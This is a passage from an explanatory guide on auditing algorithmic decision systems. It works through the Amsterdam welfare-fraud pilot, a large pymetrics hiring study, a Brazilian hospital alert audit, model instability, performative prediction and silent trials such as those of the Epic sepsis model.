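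real odds = odds according to the score × (odds of the real base rate / odds of the base rate in training)

A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. With a base rate of 50 percent in training and 7 percent in reality, the real odds are 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, or a risk of about 9 percent, which is about a sixth of what the score implied. To flag only people with a real risk of at least 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

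This calculation is only an illustration. The 7 percent is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows how many deserved investigation. Caseworkers had also chosen the training cases because they looked suspicious, so those cases differed from ordinary applications in more than their base rate. But the direction of the error is clear, and Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have reduced excess flags.

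A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or chance may have contributed in a pilot of this size. The pilot's errors affected the same groups as the caseworkers' errors had, but that could be a coincidence.

Some of the team wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that the city's own tests had shown to be biased. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

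The decision returned the screening to caseworkers, whose mistakes had affected women and Dutch nationals more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory committee that included welfare recipients, had asked the city to drop the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that did not depend on error rates differing between groups.

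### What outsiders could check

Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned only totals. This gave the journalists far more than outsiders usually get, but they had to trust the city to report the totals correctly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the totals, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

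Reproducing the results was harder. The city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they supported the same conclusions.

Accounts of the pilot conflict on whether people also screened the applications. According to the journalists' methodology, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, but the Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time. Without a parallel review, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have made the same mistakes with the same applicants.

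The city also provided its totals for only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migration background might still treat migrant women unfairly. These totals could not show whether he was right.

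## Looking below the averages: subgroups, job positions and repeated rejection

Comparisons between large groups can hide what happens inside them. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 100 of 400 (25 percent) | 15 of 100 (15 percent) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 80 of 100 (80 percent) | 240 of 400 (60 percent) | 0.75 |
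| Both jobs together | 180 of 500 (36 percent) | 255 of 500 (51 percent) | 1.42 |

In each job, Black applicants pass at less than 80 percent of the white rate. In the combined figures, they pass more often than white applicants because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where the model passes most people. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would calculate an impact ratio of 0.71 for white applicants (36 / 51) and might warn the employer about the wrong group.

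Opposite biases can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the average looks fair. In both cases, the reviewer has to calculate the ratio for each job separately, which leaves fewer people in each comparison.

### Four million applications, one position at a time

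The largest test of this kind covers software from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the results.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database, so the proxy target is resemblance to existing staff. The model recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, which on average is 58 percent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because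 a position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters can't read them all.

Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier pooled all applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data. The models recommended 58.3 percent of white, 56.8 percent of Hispanic, 53.3 percent of Asian and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, the rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants, was 0.90.

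They then tested each position separately, as the guidelines do. A position counted as having an adverse impact on a group if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the difference from the most recommended group had to be too large to put down to chance. The test for chance divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

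Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The difference counts if z is at least 1.96. For the analyst job above, p is 115 / 500, or 0.23, and z is 0.10 / 0.047, or 2.1. With a quarter as many applicants in the same proportions, z would be about 1.1, and the ratio of 0.60 would not count.

The test for chance matters because ratios from small numbers vary widely by chance. If a model passes half of all applicants regardless of race, and a position has 30 applicants from each of two groups, a given group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in five. But the test also misses real problems. With 30 applicants per group, selection rates of 50 and 30 percent would not be significantly different.

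Even so, testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by p-value, from lowest to highest, and sets a limit for each. With 772 tests, the first result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 772, or about 0.00006, the tenth needs one below 0.0006 and the hundredth one below 0.0065. The method accepts every result down to the last one that meets its limit. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted results should be false alarms.

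| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6 percent) | 82 (10.6 percent) | 25.9 percent |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5 percent) | 47 (5.3 percent) | 14.7 percent |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1 percent) | 6 (0.8 percent) | 1.6 percent |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9 percent) | 4 (0.5 percent) | 0.8 percent |

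About a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of Black people's applications because the affected positions attracted more applicants. If the models had recommended every group at these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have passed. Stanford HAI's summary says that 26 percent of Black applicants applied to such positions, but that is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7 percent.

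Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that biases in opposite directions were roughly what they had found. The table suggests a mild version of this, since only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. In management jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet five of the 34 positions had an adverse impact on them.

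### Possible causes, limits and replies

The result is surprising because pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before a client uses it. Outside researchers had confirmed this for seven models in a study that pymetrics paid for. Bommasani and colleagues have no evidence about causes. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk-taking with balloons that can pop, and someone who has gone hungry may play it more cautiously than someone who never has. The employees whose gameplay trains the models may also be mostly of one race. Another possibility is that a model passed pymetrics' tests on one set of people and was then used on a different mix of applicants.

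About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants to test the effect on Black applicants. The researchers expect that they underestimated the number of people affected. They can't say whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, whether a less discriminatory model was available, or what recruiters did with the recommendations. An adverse impact does not by itself prove that an employer broke US law. That law may not apply to many of the positions, since only about 35 percent of applicants who gave a country were in the United States.

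Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study* (placementist, 2026), a response to the wider coverage on a recruiter's website, accepts the finding about individual positions but objects to treating one vendor of games as the whole industry. Bommasani and colleagues share this reservation, and software that reads CVs may well behave differently. But the lesson about pooling doesn't depend on the vendor, and it is relevant to New York City's audit rule, whose official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

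### Combining race and sex

A reviewer can also split the applicants by two characteristics at once, such as race and gender. In the hiring data, positions with an adverse impact on Black women received 44 percent of Black women's applications, and positions with an adverse impact on Black men received 35 percent of Black men's. Both figures are higher than the 26 percent for Black applicants as a whole.

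The models recommended 53 percent of Black women and 52 percent of Black men, so neither group was treated much worse than the combined figures suggest. The split changed the comparison. The impact ratio compares each group with the most recommended one, and a position has more groups after the split. The highest of many rates tends to exceed the highest of a few, partly by chance, so the other groups' ratios fall. A reviewer who splits groups further should keep one fixed comparison group, or at least report the selection rates next to the ratios.

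### Robot Laura and the 28 flagged women

Splitting by two characteristics also changed the result for Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient seems to be getting worse. It estimates the risk from recent vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, using death in hospital as its proxy target. Eticas, which had audited the Latin American child-welfare model, examined Robot Laura for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021) describes the analysis of 2,874 records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil.

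The hospital's threshold was low, at 0.069, and the auditors say it had more to do with how many alerts the staff could handle than with extreme danger. The system flagged 31 percent of men, of whom 17 percent died, and 26 percent of women, of whom 12 percent died. As a result it missed few deaths, but about half of its alerts were for patients who survived. These are the flagged patients who died:

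| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 19 of 28 (67.9 percent) | 11 of 28 (39.3 percent) |
| 40 to 59 | 58 of 102 (56.9 percent) | 48 of 114 (42.1 percent) |
| 60 and over | 146 of 290 (50.3 percent) | 116 of 256 (45.3 percent) |
| All ages | 223 of 420 (53.1 percent) | 175 of 398 (44.0 percent) |

The auditors accepted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 when comparing groups. Men's precision was 1.21 times women's, which passed, and the age bands also passed when the auditors ignored sex. When they combined sex and age, with men aged 60 and over as the reference group, the precision ratio was 1.35 for men aged 18 to 39 and 0.78 for women of that age, so both failed. The share of deaths that the system missed also passed for sex and age separately, but it was 1.43 times the reference group's share for women aged 18 to 39 and 1.32 times for women aged 40 to 59.

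The auditors concluded from these results that the system often underestimates the risk to young women, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat this in their 2026 account. The precision figures cannot support that conclusion, because if few of the flagged women died, the system was giving women too many alerts. Much of the gap in precision between men and women follows from their different base rates, as Chouldechova's equation predicts. In this age band, 14 percent of men and 5.5 percent of women died. The system wrongly flagged 7.3 percent of surviving men (9 of 123) and 8.3 percent of surviving women (17 of 205). Even with the men's error rates, precision for women would have been only about 43 percent.

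The conclusion therefore rests on the missed deaths, and there were very few of them. Among people aged 18 to 39, the system missed one of the 12 women who died and one of the 20 men. The 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.2 to 38 percent for women and from 0.1 to 25 percent for men. If the system had flagged that one woman, young women would have had the lowest miss rate of any group. Among people aged 40 to 59, it missed four of the 52 women who died and two of the 60 men, which is hardly stronger evidence.

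The precision gap is better supported, but still uncertain. The interval for precision is 24 to 58 percent for the young women and 49 to 82 percent for the young men, and the gap could be from about 3 to 50 percentage points. If the two groups had the same precision, an exact test gives a 6 percent probability of a gap this large by chance, and this was the largest gap among three age bands.

Eticas advised telling hospital staff that the system underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39. It would be more accurate to tell them that nobody yet knows how often it misses a death in this group. Staff should also know that 39 percent of the young women it flagged died, about seven times the rate among all women of that age, so lower precision is no reason to ignore the alerts. According to IDB, the developers learned from the audit what to improve.

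### Options when a subgroup is small

Small numbers soon become a problem when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and a yes-or-no question about disability make 120 combinations. If the hospital's 2,874 patients were spread evenly among them, each would have about 24 patients and three or four deaths.

The most reliable solution is to use more data. If the true detection rate is about 90 percent, measuring it to within ten percentage points requires about 35 deaths. At a death rate of 5.5 percent, that would take about 640 women aged 18 to 39, roughly three times the 217 in the records. Robot Laura had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 centres by 2021, so there were probably enough cases. But the centres set their own thresholds, so an auditor would have to check that combining their data made sense.

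Another option is to merge groups. Eticas merged its original age bands into three and left out seven patients under 18, because it could not validate the system for so few. Leaving a group out is reasonable only if the hospital knows that the system is untested for these patients.

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging groups and treating each on its own. It moves every group's estimate towards the overall figure, and moves it further when the group is small. The weight on a group's own result is

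v² / (v² + e²)

where v is how much the true figures typically vary between groups and e is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose precision really varies by about six percentage points. For the young women e is 9.2 points, so their own result gets a weight of 0.30. Their estimate moves from 39 percent to 46, because precision for all patients is 49 percent. The young men's estimate falls from 68 percent to 55. The gap shrinks from 29 points to nine, about the same as the gap between all men and all women.

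Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they understate the problem for a small group that really is unusual, which is the kind of group the reviewer is looking for. They also depend on v, which an analyst can estimate only roughly from a handful of groups. It is best to report the pooled estimate alongside the raw counts.

Nobody can list in advance every combination that might matter, so software can search for badly served groups. A simple method is to train a small decision tree to predict where the main model makes mistakes. It might find that the benefits office wrongly flags many applicants who have both two part-time jobs and a recent change of address. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method for auditors who can only submit cases and see the answers. The algorithm chooses informative cases to estimate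 the largest gap in average decisions between any two groups, and to find where in the data the gaps are widest. One version accounts for a model owner who alters some answers to hide a gap. The method compares decisions, not mistakes, so it would not have found missed deaths. A very small subgroup also contributes little to the overall gap, because that gap is an average.

A search through many subgroups will turn up some gaps by chance. If a reviewer tests 200 subgroups that the model treats alike, about ten will have a gap that is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the largest of these may look dramatic. The reviewer can guard against this by searching in one half of the records and testing only the groups found there in the other half. On average, fewer than one of ten chance findings would survive. But each half has fewer cases, so the reviewer will miss some real gaps too.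 The correction in the hiring study probably also discarded some real gaps when it removed 54 of the 136 positions with an apparent adverse impact on Black applicants.

For a group as small as the young women in the hospital, reading the files may be more useful. In an afternoon, a doctor could go through the 17 alerts for women who survived and the one missed death. Some of those women may have survived only because staff responded to the alert, in which case the alert was right.

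### When the same applicant is rejected every time

The hiring records also made it possible to follow people from one employer to the next. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know how often the models rejected someone for every position they applied to, and whether this happened more often than it would if the decisions were independent. If they were, the chance of being rejected for all of them would be the product of the positions' rejection rates. Someone who applied to three positions that reject 30, 40 and 50 percent of applicants would have a 6 percent chance (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) of being rejected for all three.

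Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were rejected from all of them. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, about 3 percent would be. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent were rejected every time, compared with 0.02 percent by the same rough calculation. In their own comparison, which uses each position's rejection rate, the researchers also found that more people than expected were rejected every time, at every number of applications.

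The figure for ten applications has drawn the most attention, but only 522 people applied to that many positions, so it represents about 21 people. As placementist points out, 84 percent of applicants applied only once. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, of whom about 3,600 were rejected everywhere.

Repeated rejections partly result from how Pymetrics scores applicants. It stores a person's gameplay and reuses it for 330 days, so one poor session can count against them in later applications. Employers also shared 42 of the models, which give an applicant the same score each time, but few applicants were scored by the same model twice. More often, they were scored by different models that gave similar weight to the same games.

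But some excess would occur without a shared vendor. Applicants differ in ability, so careful interviewers working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality. For comparison, they used an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would give. Among those with four applications, it was 28.9 percent, against a predicted 33.3 percent.

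This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which left no weak candidates for the companies to agree on. A fair comparison would need real applicants whom unrelated companies had screened. The study therefore shows that the same people failed repeatedly, but not how much of this came from relying on one vendor.

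The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, which is possible because these models always give the same answer to the same input. Each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to models they could plausibly have encountered, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. Few people in the data applied close to 25 times, at least through pymetrics.

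### When equally accurate models disagree

A rejection is harder to defend if another, equally accurate model would have accepted the same person. To find out how often this happens, the developers can train perhaps 100 versions of the model and discard the less accurate ones, as in the search for a less discriminatory model. The versions differ only in their random starting points and selections of training records. The developers then score the same people with all the remaining versions and count how many reject each person.

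Suppose the benefits office does this for its 1,000 applicants, and every version flags 140 of them with about the same accuracy:

| Applicants | Versions that flag each of them | Number flagged by a typical version |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | All | 80 |
| 120 | Half | 60 |
| 800 | None | 0 |

Whichever version the office uses, 60 of its 140 flags depend on chance in training. If q is the share of versions that flag a person, two versions chosen at random will disagree about that person with probability 2 × q × (1 − q). This is 50 percent for each of the 120 people in the middle row, so two versions typically disagree about 60 applicants. Measuring accuracy or comparing selection rates would not reveal this.

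The reviewer should also compare how many people in each group have such unstable results, because predictions tend to be less stable for groups with few training records. Retraining captures only one source of disagreement. Filling gaps in the data in another sensible way, or using another reasonable set of inputs, might change the result for still more people, so these choices are worth varying too.

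Sometimes a much simpler test is enough, and anyone who can submit the same CV twice can run it. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that when the campaign group tested two recruitment platforms, the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. The pymetrics models would pass this test because they always give the same output for the same input, but a model can consistently repeat a result that was due to chance in the first place.

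The office could average the scores of all the versions, which makes the result much less dependent on one training run. It could also send the 120 uncertain cases to a caseworker, or choose among them by an open lottery. But it can't honestly tell any of these claimants that their claim stood out in the data as suspicious.

### When arbitrary exclusion becomes a wrong

Most people accept some luck in hiring, so unstable results may not wrong anyone. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is not usually a moral problem in itself. An employer who turns someone down for a poor reason makes a bad decision, but other employers may decide differently. When many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, an arbitrary result can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities without good reason.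 Creel and Hellman think this systematic exclusion is of moral concern.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of the same 1,000 applicants, so that the average applicant is wrongly rejected once. If the employers' mistakes are independent, almost certainly nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If the employers share one model, 100 people are wrongly rejected by all ten and the other 900 by none. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would notice the difference in its own figures.

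Creel also co-wrote the hiring study, which bears on only part of the argument. It documents repeated rejection, though the simulation found nobody whom all the models rejected. It cannot establish that the rejections were arbitrary, because some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the jobs. Retraining the models could help to distinguish arbitrary rejection from unsuitability. If someone was rejected for four positions, but half of the equally accurate versions of those models would have recommended them, luck played a large part. If nearly every version rejected them, the cause is either a real difference in suitability or a mistake that all the versions share, such as a poor proxy target.

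An employer cannot run this check alone because it sees only its own applicants. It can ask the vendor which other employers use the same model, how long the vendor reuses an applicant's results, and how many people in a random sample would be rejected by nearly all of the vendor's models. Pymetrics provided that last number when researchers asked.

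## Testing whether decisions improve before launch

The checks described so far cover scores, records and selection rates. A model can pass them all and still leave people worse off, because the result depends on what staff do with a score and whether that action helps. An organisation has to test the decisions as well as the predictions to find this out before a full launch.

### How an accurate model can make treatment worse

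*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. Because the therapy has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive six months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

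Suppose that 100 of 200 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 percent of them survive with or without radiotherapy. The other 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 percent of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 percent without it.

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50 percent) |
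| Hospital follows the model | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40 percent) |

Twenty more patients die after the change, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the launch had gone well. Before the change, 100 patients survived and 100 died, which makes 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. In 3,600 pairs, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranks them correctly. In 4,800, both had the same kind of tumour and therefore the same score, which counts as half right. The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000, or 0.60. After the change, 80 patients survive and 120 die, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and ties on 4,000, so its AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71.

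The model predicts the wrong thing. The hospital needs to know how much radiotherapy improves each patient's chance of survival. It makes no difference for slow tumours and adds 20 percentage points for fast ones. If the hospital knew this, it could treat only the patients with fast tumours, which would halve the number of treatments and keep survival at 50 percent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each possible treatment. Building them requires data from large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This hospital's records could not be used to estimate the effect of radiotherapy, because every patient had received it.

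The case is invented, but doctors do sometimes treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare such patients treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### What a change in AUC or calibration reveals

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether their tumour grows quickly. Doctors used to ignore this characteristic and treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, so one group gets the treatment and the other does not. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group is certain to have or avoid the outcome.

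Under these assumptions, the AUC after launch will stay the same or rise if the treatment does not make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and will fall if it makes the outcome less likely in both, however well the model predicted on the old records. The policy is harmful if it withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or gives a group one that hurts, whether the AUC rises or falls. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

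A good policy can also make a model look worse. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in two groups of 100 patients, whose risks without treatment are 40 percent and 10 percent. Doctors start treating the high-risk group, which halves its risk. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the groups' outcomes are now more similar. If a hospital withdrew the model because of the lower AUC, the 20 heart attacks that treatment had prevented would return.

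In this simple case, the change in AUC can still reveal whether the policy did harm. Only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. To interpret a rise or fall, the reviewer needs to know whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted outcome is desirable:

| Predicted outcome | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
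| Desirable, such as survival | Everyone | Harm: low scorers do worse without treatment | Benefit: low scorers do better without treatment |
| Desirable, such as survival | No one | Benefit: high scorers do better with treatment | Harm: high scorers do worse with treatment |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Benefit: low scorers do better without treatment | Harm: low scorers do worse without treatment |
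| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | No one | Harm: high scorers do worse with treatment | Benefit: high scorers do better with treatment |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to look for harm after a model has launched without a proper test, and do not recommend relying on it for new models. It also applies to few situations, because most doctors treat some patients and not others, and most models use many characteristics.

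Checking calibration after launch would have revealed the change in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts that 40 percent of patients with fast tumours will survive, but after launch only 20 percent do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after launch only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. A calibrated prediction equals the group's actual survival rate, so a model that is calibrated both before and after launch has not changed the survival rate in any group.

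Any model that changes outcomes will lose some calibration, whether it helps or harms. The prediction of 40 percent survival for fast tumours would have been just as wrong if survival had risen to 60 percent instead of falling to 20 percent. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new records, which makes things worse in the radiotherapy example. The retrained model predicts 60 percent survival for slow tumours and 20 percent for fast ones. It is perfectly calibrated, and its predictions seem to confirm that treating fast tumours is pointless.

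### Predictions that change their own data

Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that the data an organisation collects depend on the model it has deployed. The patrol loops described earlier changed which crimes police recorded, but here the outcome itself changes. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples. A prediction that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving care and the patient then dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted can be self-defeating if it prompts a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission.

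Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the theory, which began with a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once an organisation deploys it. A model θ* is stable if no other settings would predict its own data better:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

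A model is stable if retraining it on the data it helped to create gives back the same model. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), the standard results guarantee that repeated retraining will reach a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. How weak the response must be depends on the curvature of the error measure, which is how sharply the error grows as the model's settings move away from the best ones.

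Hardt also analyses a simple kind of feedback in which an outcome has one part that doesn't depend on the model and another that is proportional to the prediction. Suppose 6 percent of a lender's customers would default at its standard interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts more risk, and each predicted percentage point adds half a point to the real default rate:

real rate = 6 + 0.5 × predicted rate

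A model trained on loans at the standard interest rate predicts that 6 percent will default. Charging extra interest based on that prediction raises the real default rate to 9 percent, so the retrained model predicts 9. The real rate then rises to 10.5, then 11.25, and gradually approaches 12, where the prediction and the real rate agree. Retraining settles because each percentage point added to the prediction raises the real default rate by less than one point. If it raised the real rate by 1.2 points, the predictions would go from 6 to 13.2 to 21.8 percent and keep climbing. A penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even then, but the predictions will understate the real rate.

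At a default rate of 12 percent, the lender's model is accurate and stable, but the interest the lender charges causes half of the defaults. The lender could discover this early by measuring the strength of the feedback. The actual default rate first rose by 3 points and then by 1.5, and dividing the second rise by the first gives a strength of 0.5. This works only if nothing else that affects defaults, such as the economy, changed in the meantime.

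The same decision rule can also have several stable models. Suppose the hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone with a predicted survival above 30 percent. If its model predicts 60 percent survival for slow tumours and 40 percent for fast ones, the hospital treats everyone and the predictions come true. A model from another hospital, which already withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, predicts 60 and 20 percent. If the first hospital adopts that model, it stops treating fast tumours, so these predictions also come true, and 20 more of its 200 patients die.

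Choosing the more accurate of the two models would be a mistake, because 40 percent of patients survive under it and half survive under the other. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the other model, because an outcome that nearly always goes the same way is easier to predict. Researchers call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible error on the data that results from its own use. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. In this example, more patients die under the optimal model. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so an organisation that cares about survival has to measure it separately.

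### Silent trials

The safest test on live cases is a silent trial, in which the model scores them but nobody acts on the scores. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether infants have an obstructed kidney. The model's AUC was 0.90 on the developers' data but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. Because the trial was silent, this failure did not affect any infant's care. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the proportion with the obstruction on each side, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

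A silent trial can also reveal mistakes that tests on old records miss. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, gives the example of developers who exclude some patients for reasons known only after the model would have made its prediction. In live use, the model has to score those patients too. The benefits office might find that a third of its applications arrive without the income data the model relies on, or that the score appears two days after a caseworker has decided.

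*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* says the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If the benefits office expects a detection rate of about 60 percent and wants to measure it to within ten percentage points, the trial needs to include about 92 wrong payments. With a base rate of 8 percent, that takes about 1,150 applications. Measuring the rate to within five points takes about 4,600 applications. These figures assume the office learns the truth about every application, so if it checks only a random sample, the trial has to run longer. A hospital that predicts six-month survival also has to wait six months after scoring its last patient.

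During the trial, staff should record their usual decisions without seeing the scores. The office can then count the cases in which the model would have recommended something different. If there are 30 such cases in 1,000, acting on the scores could change at most those 30 decisions, however high the AUC. An expert can also read those 30 files and judge whether the staff's decision or the model's recommendation was better in each.

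A silent trial cannot show what happens once people act on the scores. The radiotherapy model would pass one. Doctors would still be treating everyone, so 60 percent of patients with slow tumours and 40 percent of those with fast ones would survive, as predicted.

Silent trials are also underused. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that they have received less attention than developing algorithms or formally evaluating them in clinics. McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, would like them to become mandatory in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

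### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows the risk of relying on a vendor's own figures. More than half of US hospitals use it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found the AUC of 0.63 mentioned earlier.

Much of the difference from Epic's higher figures came from what counted as a correct prediction. As one of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Clinicians miss some cases, so this was an incomplete proxy for sepsis, and a warning is of little use once a doctor has started treatment. The researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to that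 of US health authorities and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

The model sent alerts for 18 percent of patients, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. In 1,000 hospital stays, staff would get alerts for 180 patients, about 22 of whom had sepsis, and the model would miss about 44 others who had it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that this many alerts can tire staff and undermine any benefit.

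Hospitals could have discovered this with a silent trial, but each would have needed its own because the model's performance varied between hospitals. A later study, the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Researchers at Northwell Health have since reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and TechTarget reports that the tools' performance was modest.

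Predicting sepsis may still be useful. Another warning system led to more treatment, and at a hospital that introduced a third, fewer patients died afterwards than before. But before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence, and this is also the main difficulty with pilots.

### Limited pilots

In a pilot, staff use the scores for real decisions, but only in one office or for a limited number of cases. This can reveal problems that a silent trial would miss, such as staff being unable to find the score on the screen, investigators falling behind on the flags, or applicants misunderstanding the letter that tells them about an investigation. A pilot also exposes real people to the model's mistakes, so the office should decide in advance what results would make it stop. Amsterdam's pilot served its purpose by revealing that the model's bias had shifted to different groups.

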